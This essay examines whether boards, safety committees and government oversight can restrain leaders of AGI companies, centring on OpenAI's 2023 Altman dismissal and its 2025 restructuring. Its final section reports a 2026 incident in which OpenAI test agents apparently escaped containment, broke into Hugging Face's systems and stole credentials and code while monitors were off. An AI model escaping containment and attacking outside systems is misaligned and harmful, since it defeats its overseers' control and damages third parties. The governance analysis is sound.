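# Whether boards, open meetings and government oversight can restrain the leaders of a company building AGI

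## What a board can do about its chief executive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies are trying to build it. They are called frontier AI developers because they train models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. They acknowledge severe risks in their own documents. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that AI might bring "fundamental threats to humanity" as well as enormous benefits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as one of its risk categories, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

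In each company, a small group of executives decides how much of this risk to take. The board has the most direct legal power over those executives, so proposals for restraining them tend to begin there. These include recording board meetings, filling the board with cautious directors, giving a separate body power over board seats or model releases, and adding government oversight. How much these measures would add depends on what boards can already do and why they so often don't do it.

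### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, who together form the board. The board oversees the company and appoints and dismisses its chief executive. The chief executive and the other executives hire the staff and run the business from day to day. Most large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter requires a company's board to manage its business or direct those who do. In a large company, the board directs the executives at periodic meetings and leaves the management to them.

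Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any director, with or without a reason. A company's charter can change this by giving one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Anthropic did this to create its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

A board can remove its chief executive without a court order, by a majority vote at a meeting with enough directors present, unless the company's own rules require more. Boards also set executives' pay and approve or refuse large commitments. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists the usual functions of a board at a venture-backed startup: hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay, stock options and the budget, and advising on long-term strategy. The paper adds that investors in such companies commonly insist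 on board seats. A non-employee director may therefore still have a large stake in the company's growth.

Directors can also demand information. Delaware Business Court Insider's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) explains that a director may inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, a broader right than shareholders have. Using it against a reluctant company can be slow. In one Delaware case, a director had to sue his own company, and the court officer recommended giving him certain materials that the other directors already received. Most directors never sue. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, points out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management gives them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on executives' reports, so they ordinarily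 learn about the chief executive's decisions from the chief executive.

### Which decisions reach the board

The most important decisions at a frontier AI developer are whether to train a more capable model, how to use it inside the company, whether to release it, how well to guard it against theft, and what to disclose about it. Delaware's corporate statute requires the board to approve a merger, but not any of these decisions. Whether directors see them depends on each company's internal rules and habits.

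A board will usually see a big training run as a request for money, in a budget or a contract for computing power. Directors can refuse it, but a budget doesn't show what the model might be able to do. Security is a familiar subject for boards, and Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counts watching for cyberattacks among the core functions of board-level oversight. But directors are more likely to hear about a breach than to decide how much protection a model needs. Executives also draft most of what a company discloses. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers have published policies on how they will keep the risks of their models acceptable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023.

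Decisions about releasing models have the clearest route to the board. In December 2023 OpenAI announced that its board could hold back a model even after the company's leadership had judged it safe (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*, 2023). In its early scaling policy, which set rules for handling more dangerous models, Anthropic promised to share test results promptly with its board. Neither commitment makes a board vote the normal step before a launch.

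The decision to use a model inside the company is the one directors are most likely to miss. Internal use has no launch date and no customer, so nothing forces the board to discuss it. Yet a model that people cannot reliably control could do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

### What the law asks of directors

Delaware judges rarely second-guess a board. Under the business judgment rule, as described in the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a court will leave a decision alone, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted with due care and in good faith. Directors fail to act with due care only if they are grossly negligent, which means departing drastically from what a careful director would do, and even then a company's charter can spare them from paying damages. The rule therefore protects a board whether it dismisses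 a successful chief executive for taking too many risks or considers the same risks and lets the chief executive carry on.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and to monitor it. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) applied this duty to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers received ten positive tests for listeria during 2014, and the directors heard about none of them. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular time for discussing it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because a board must try to stay informed about a danger so central to the business.

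Directors' legal duty to oversee their company requires little more than that they try. After two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, Boeing settled a shareholder lawsuit for $237.5 million and created a board committee on aerospace safety. Safety then came up at every board meeting. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case. The directors had received reports that employees were still wrongly certifying work as complete, with no meaningful improvement, but they had also heard what managers were doing about it. Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, meaning that they knowingly neglected their duty, and an unsuccessful effort doesn't meet that standard.

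Zurn also distinguished business risk, which directors may judge for themselves, from the risk of breaking the law, which they may not choose to take. If no statute forbids training or using a particular AI model, a court would probably treat the danger as business risk, however large. This was still untested in May 2026, when Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI. Executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, but shareholders who sue over it must show bad faith, as they must when suing directors.

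Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, are public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors only have to be informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The public cannot sue to enforce this duty; only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. In a private company worth $500 billion, that stake would be worth $10 billion. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

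Directors of a public benefit corporation can turn down a profitable release with less fear of a shareholder lawsuit, but hardly anyone can force them to turn one down. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

### Four conditions for restraint

To restrain an executive, an overseer needs information, motive, authority and staying power. Information means knowing what the executive is doing and how dangerous it is. Motive is the will to object, even when objecting might hurt the overseer's friendships, reputation or share value. Authority is the legal right to refuse a plan or dismiss the person behind it. Staying power is the ability to make a decision hold when staff, investors and partners oppose it. Schuett and colleagues come close to this list when they ask whether directors have the expertise,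 structures and willingness to act on a risk. Staying power needs separate treatment because a board that has the other three can still fail to restrain its chief executive.

The directors of Market Basket, a chain of ninety supermarkets in New England, dismissed the same chief executive twice, which comes close to a natural experiment. Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, recounts both dismissals. In 2014 the board fired Arthur T. Demoulas, who had withheld information from it. Employees walked out for weeks, customers stayed away, and many suppliers refused to fill orders. With the company close to bankruptcy, Demoulas and his three sisters bought out the rival branch of the family for $1.6 billion, and he returned to his job.

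The sisters later fell out with him and, over about five years, put three independent directors on the five-member board. In spring 2025 those three heard rumours of another walkout. They suspended Demoulas pending an investigation, along with two of his lieutenants, his two children and his brother-in-law. Boston 25 News dates the suspension to May and the dismissal to September. Demoulas fought back through the press and social media, but this time he did not get his job back, and Laster upheld the dismissal in April 2026.

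The directors had enough votes both times. In 2025 they also expected a fight and had already removed the people best placed to organise one. That probably helped, though one family's dispute isn't enough evidence to be sure. OpenAI's board also had enough votes to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was reinstated five days later.

Each proposed measure is aimed mainly at one or two of the conditions:

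- Recorded meetings are meant to supply information, above all to people who were not in the room. They may add some motive, since a director who ignored a warning would have done so on the record.
- Cautious directors are meant to supply motive. Their votes carry no more authority than anyone else's.
- Government involvement is meant to supply authority and staying power. Employees can threaten to follow a dismissed chief executive to a rival, but moving to another company in the same country does not take them beyond its regulators. Inspectors may also find things out for themselves. Motive is less certain, because a government may want its companies to go faster.

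A separate body with power over board seats or releases is meant to have the authority to restrain the chief executive, and also the motive if its members have no financial stake in the company.

### A worked example

Restraint needs all four conditions, so a weakness in any one lowers the chance that it succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that in a future dispute the chance of adequate information is 0.5, of motive 0.5, of authority 0.9 and of staying power 0.3. If the four are independent, the chance that restraint succeeds is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0675, or about 7%. The table shows what this chance becomes if one or two of the conditions are certain.

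| What becomes certain | Chance that restraint succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Authority | 8% |
| Information | 14% |
| Motive | 14% |
| Staying power | 23% |
| Information and staying power | 45% |

Perfect information doubles the board's chance of success, but failure remains far more likely. Extra authority barely helps, because the board in this example already has nearly all it needs. Someone who thinks staff would accept a dismissal would use different numbers and get a different ranking of the measures.

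The calculation assumes that the four conditions are independent, which is probably false. Learning of a danger can create the will to stop it. If directors have the motive 80% of the time when they are informed and 20% of the time when they are not, the average stays at 50%, but the starting chance is about 11%, and perfect information raises it to 22%. One condition can also make another less likely. For instance, the directors most willing to intervene may be the ones employees trust least. With the same four starting figures, the true chance could be anywhere from zero, if directors never have both information and motive, to 30%, if staying power occurs only when the other three conditions are met.

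A board can also restrain a chief executive without a confrontation, because an executive who expects the board to object may drop a plan before it comes to a vote. In a small example from Market Basket, the directors received an annual budget from 2019 to 2021 because the company's loan agreement required one. Once the company had repaid the loan, Demoulas, the chief executive, stopped providing it. The lender did not need to step in while the debt lasted, and its ability to do so was presumably enough to make him provide the budget.

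Fear of dismissal can also lead an executive to hide a plan instead of dropping it. This is more likely when the board is poorly informed. The fear also depends on the executive's estimate of the four conditions. A chief executive who is confident that the staff would force a reinstatement within days has little reason to fear dismissal, even by a fully informed board.

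## OpenAI in November 2023, a dismissal reversed in five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders needed very large sums for research, so they created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's board and capped investors' profits from it. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, describes an unusual arrangement in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a seat on the board, and no investor could vote a director out. Under OpenAI's charter, the directors owed their primary duty to humanity.

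OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 allowed a majority of the board to add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six. Three members worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) described these three as independent and said they held no equity in the company.

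### How a majority formed

Most details about the preceding months come from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose.

Dismissing Altman took four votes out of six, so the three non-employee directors needed Sutskever. He had been considering the dismissal for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified in October 2025 that he had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Several departures in quick succession had created such a majority.

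That majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman had lied to another director by claiming that McCauley, too, wanted Toner gone. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argues that removing Toner would have given Altman a majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. This would have required Sutskever's vote, but by then Sutskever wanted Altman out, which Altman presumably didn't know.

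Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the non-employee directors. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it through a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with several of the colleagues they concerned. He suggested people the directors might want to question, but he did not know whether anyone had questioned them.

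### Friday to Tuesday

On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, but expected him to stay on as president. Murati became interim chief executive. The public statement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without examples. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it", and that they replied it was too late to stop. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had about a minute's notice. Brockman resigned that day. SiliconANGLE (2023) names three researchers who also left, including Aleksander Madry, who headed a team evaluating potential risks from AI.

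The directors explained little more over the weekend. In a statement to employees quoted by Fortune (2023), the company ruled out malfeasance and any problem with finances, safety, security or privacy, and attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communications". According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors meanwhile heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal "an evil coup".

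OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that Toner was the most supportive of it. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

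Murati, the interim chief executive, wanted to bring Altman and Brockman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

By Monday more than 700 of about 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Nadella had promised Altman a job and said Microsoft would welcome anyone else from OpenAI, so the employees had somewhere to go together. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal coincided with a tender offer in which they could expect to sell some of their shares.

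Sutskever also signed the letter. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. The other three members of the now four-person board still outnumbered him, and nobody had the legal power to remove them. They gave in anyway, and on Tuesday, November 21, the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

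Of the four directors who had voted against Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, told the court she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

### What the directors say they had not been told

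Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. She described a pattern in Altman's behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. In her best-known example, the board learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being informed. She had told the same story on a podcast in 2024, where she also accused Altman of "outright lying to the board" in some cases, according to Marcus's transcript in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*.

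The nonprofit's board had to oversee the business beneath it, and it relied mostly on what Altman and his staff told it. McCauley, a board member, testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Murati said that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth.

Shivon Zilis, a director until earlier in 2023, had a different concern, about Altman's judgment. OpenAI had considered a large energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two men disclosed that interest to the board and did not vote on the deal. Zilis still thought the deal was a strange bet on an unproven technology.

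One allegation directly concerned safety. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague thought GPT-4 Turbo had to go before an internal safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had opposed it.

Most of these witnesses had some reason to be unfriendly. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats. Murati now runs her own AI company, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children. Sutskever, however, had reason to favor OpenAI, since he still had a financial stake in it and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. The accounts agree closely, but this is partly because Sutskever had relied on Murati for information. He testified that he had since learned "the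 critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

### Altman's answer, the review and the verdict

Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He regretted what he called misunderstandings, and accepted that trust had broken down and that he and the directors had a big difference of opinion.

The new board had already commissioned an inquiry, for which a special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

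According to OpenAI, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm found that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons, which did not include concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

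That last finding does not settle whether the dismissal was justified, because a board may dismiss a chief executive whose conduct does not oblige it to. The summary also does not state whether Altman had misled anyone. The people who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the change that brought him back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but without the full report outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. Toner and McCauley responded in a statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

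After the review, Altman returned to the board and three new directors joined it. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline might give future directors some of the information that the board that dismissed Altman got only through Murati and Sutskever.

On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury in Musk's lawsuit took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. No court has therefore decided whether Altman misled the board or whether the directors had good grounds to dismiss him. A verdict on the merits might not have answered either question, because Musk's claims were about the use of charitable assets and personal enrichment.

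### Why the board lost

Of the four conditions for restraint, the board clearly had authority, which it kept to the end. The directors also had the motive to act, and three of them had no shares to lose. Their information was weaker. They knew enough to distrust Altman, but much of their evidence was second-hand, and they had nothing ready that would persuade employees or Microsoft. They had almost no staying power. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

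Many observers attribute the failure to poor preparation. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about the lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Some witnesses at the trial accused the board of following bad legal advice, though experts quoted by Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Market Basket's directors prepared for a walkout in 2025, whereas OpenAI's board chose an interim chief executive who within days wanted Altman back. This contrast supports the view that poor preparation was to blame.

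But better preparation would also have been risky. To brief Microsoft, question witnesses and find a lasting successor, the directors would have had to tell more people about their plan. Any of those people could have warned Altman, who needed to win over only one of the four directors. Without involving outsiders, though, the directors could still have written an explanation with examples, waited for the share sale to finish, or asked Murati whether she would stand by the decision.

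A more pessimistic explanation is that the structure could never have worked. The board controlled a legal entity, but the business depended on Microsoft's computing power and on employees who could leave. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". Ann Lipton, a law professor, predicted to Bloomberg Law that other businesses would avoid splitting themselves between a nonprofit and a for-profit.

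The evidence for this is suggestive, because nobody tested the employees' threat to leave. Signing a letter is much easier than leaving, and only a handful of people are known to have resigned by the Monday. A board can also win any such confrontation if it is prepared to lose the company, which seems to have been Toner's point to the executives. But winning would have achieved little if the same researchers had resumed their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority. The directors therefore had a reason to give in even if they cared nothing for OpenAI's value.

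Some of those involved deny that safety was at issue. After stepping down from the board, Toner wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", and WilmerHale agreed. If they are right, the dismissal did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. The directors never asked employees to give up a release or showed them evidence of a particular danger, and some employees might have sided with a board that did.

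Honesty and safety are hard to separate here, though, because directors can't judge the risks described in a chief executive's reports unless they can trust those reports. McCauley testified that her doubts about oversight grew when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to 97.9 WEVE.

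The board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, and it probably failed so fast because it was poorly prepared. It is much less certain that a well-prepared board would have won, since the share sale and Microsoft's interest in hiring the staff would have been there anyway. The financial pressure has grown since. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million, and Brockman put his own at nearly $30 billion.

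### The two-thirds rule

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured. Its business became OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the group's directors. Under the new bylaws, dismissing the chief executive takes a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, where it used to take a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The rule became public through David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) summarises his analysis.

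How much harder this makes a dismissal depends on the size of the board:

| Non-employee directors with a vote | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Directors who can block a dismissal under the two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

In May 2026, OpenAI Group had seven voting directors. If Altman was the only employee among them, the other six could vote on his dismissal, and it would take four votes to remove him, the same number as a simple majority of the six. He would then need three allies to keep his job, because the rule counts only the votes of non-employee directors. Shopifreaks reports that he would need only two, which would be right if his own vote counted.

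The rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023 either. Sutskever was an employee, so only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner would have had a vote, and all three wanted Altman gone. The rule will matter more if the board grows or if its non-employee directors disagree.

The argument for a higher voting threshold is stability. In 2023 four directors upended a company of about 750 employees by dismissing its chief executive, and one of them changed his mind within three days. A higher threshold makes a dismissal less likely to depend on one wavering vote. Investors and partners can commit money with less fear that the chief executive will suddenly be replaced. Employees may also be readier to accept a decision that most of the board supports. If so, the rule would slightly reduce the board's authority but make its decisions somewhat more likely to last.

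But the rule can also protect a chief executive whom most directors want to remove. On a board with nine non-employee directors, five could conclude that the chief executive was hiding a serious danger and still lose to the other four. Evidence about a new kind of risk is seldom conclusive, so such a split is quite likely. A chief executive who can count on a few loyal directors also has less reason to drop a plan the others dislike. According to Shopifreaks, most governance organisations think supermajority rules entrench managers. It cites a 2024 finding by ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, that the share of large US companies with such rules had fallen to just over a third. That figure covers supermajority rules in general, so it does not show how many companies protect their chief executive this way.

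The Foundation might be able to get round the rule by first replacing the directors who were protecting the chief executive. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time. But the two boards have almost the same members. The restructuring gave every Foundation director a voting seat on OpenAI Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. If the Foundation's board had eight members in May 2026 and decided by simple majority, replacing anyone against Altman's wishes would have taken five votes, at least four of them from people who could already vote to dismiss him directly. Replacing directors first would help only if the two boards' membership diverged, and it would give a chief executive more time to rally the staff.

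## OpenAI's safety committee since 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have run charitable projects in health care, education and science, with no more say over OpenAI's models than any other minority shareholder. Two state attorneys general were in a position to object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets there.

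OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 after the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit, as the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of OpenAI Group. In late October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a similar statement from Delaware. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics that includes lawyers from two advocacy groups and a former OpenAI employee, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It judged the result much better than the first plan but weaker than OpenAI's previous structure.

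### Who appoints and removes directors

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them. OpenAI Group's shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. After the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft owned 27% (Fortune, 2026). If every share carries one vote, the Foundation cannot block a shareholder removal alone, but the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director without its support.

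Investors have no vote on the Foundation's board, and the Safety and Security Committee, which reviews the safety of OpenAI's models, is a committee of the Foundation. An investor angry about a delayed release could try to unseat directors of OpenAI Group but could not remove anyone from the committee that ordered the delay.

The Foundation's control lasts only as long as it keeps its Class N shares, and its board is free to give them up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission or a serious reduction in the rights of those shares. The attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general has no veto and would have to go to court to object, but the notice gives the state time to do so before the change happens.

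### What the committee can do

OpenAI Group's directors must usually weigh shareholders' interests, but on safety and security its charter lets them consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to the members of the Safety and Security Committee.

The rule that only the mission counts plainly bars directors from refusing a safeguard because it would cost investors money. It is less clear whether it restrains a director who wants to move fast for other reasons. That director could argue that an early release serves humanity because a more careless company would otherwise take the lead, or because the revenue will pay for safety research. Most commercial arguments can be restated this way. According to Fortune, OpenAI also dropped every reference to safety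 from the mission statement in its 2025 tax filing. The filing does not change the legal mission, which the agreements preserve and which Delaware's Department of Justice describes as including the safe development of AGI. Even so, how much caution the rule requires depends on how the directors interpret that mission.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs at each level. The committee can demand further measures or halt a release even when a model meets the framework's requirements. OpenAI Group and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

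The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post since before the restructuring. He may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security.

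These rights ensure that the chair knows as much as OpenAI Group's directors, but not that the directors are well informed. If executives had told the board nothing about ChatGPT's launch in 2022, an observer with the same papers would have learned of it from social media, as the directors would. The Foundation has a separate right to reasonable access to OpenAI Group's research, models and employees, which the committee could use to get information that the board papers leave out.

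The nonprofit's board voted in September 2024 to give the committee its authority. The Foundation must notify California before materially changing that authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. Under the memorandum, the committee will keep its power to halt releases, so a board that abolished this power would probably face a lawsuit. Smaller changes, such as narrowing which decisions the committee reviews, would be harder to challenge.

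### Two requests for delay

Most of what is publicly known about the committee's work comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes from the transcript. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its members had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before their final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

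When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has. He gave it under oath, but as a director of the Foundation he had a reason to present the committee as effective.

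The testimony is hard for outsiders to judge because it is not public which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. The delays could have been anything from a routine two days to finish a test to a remarkable two months during a race with Anthropic and Google. Some may also have happened before the agreements were made in October 2025, since the committee already existed by then.

The lack of pushback so far could mean either that OpenAI's executives accept the committee's authority or that the committee has only asked for things they were willing to give. If the committee refused to release a finished model that customers and investors were waiting for, the executives' response would help show which is true, but nothing suggests that this has happened. The committee has therefore shown that it has authority and at least some motive to use it, but not that its authority would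 survive if executives resisted.

The committee may also have more influence than its two formal requests suggest. Staff who expect its questions may run more tests in advance or delay a model's release until they have better answers, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often this happens.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them, broke into Hugging Face's systems, and took credentials and private code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe case of its kind that the company has found.

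The warning signs began two months earlier. The dates below come mainly from *Not For Private Gain*, which took many of them from OpenAI's own reports.

| Date in 2026 | What people at the two companies did |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team notices that agents meant to be isolated are communicating, but does not understand the significance |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the tests and advise that stopping them is not required |
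| July 4 | An internal server crashes because of the agents, and OpenAI patches it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that someone has broken into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research groups publish their own investigation |

OpenAI's staff had two clear occasions to stop, on June 27 and after the crash on July 4, but carried on both times. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to realise that its own models were behind it, and by then Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

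Much less is known about what the committee did. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced a review by the company and outside advisers "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". In a later copy of the same page, OpenAI promised to discuss the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. Overseeing a review could mean choosing its questions and deciding who carries it out, which is a much larger role than hearing the results at the end. The two statements are compatible, but it is unclear how much the committee shaped the review.

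It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the events of May and June, or whether it had approved tests of the models with reduced safeguards. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, noted in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

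The committee is best known for its power to halt a release, but there was no release to halt in this case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model meant only for internal use. The committee can also oversee safety practices in both the development and release of models, and it can require changes. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these tests. The committee could presumably have required them if it had known they were missing.

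In the committee's defence, the staff closest to the tests misread the signs. If they had informed a few part-time directors on June 27, they would probably have advised them that there was no need to stop, and the directors would probably have taken that advice. The committee had a better chance of preventing the attack months earlier, by requiring monitors on every test of a dangerous model and a report to the committee whenever an agent got out. Someone with Kolter's expertise could have thought of both measures. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee had tried to introduce them.

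The incident therefore counts against OpenAI's oversight as a whole, but it doesn't show which part failed. If nobody told the committee about the earlier escapes, it lacked the information it needed. If it knew about them and let the tests continue, its motive or judgment was at fault, and better reporting would not have helped.

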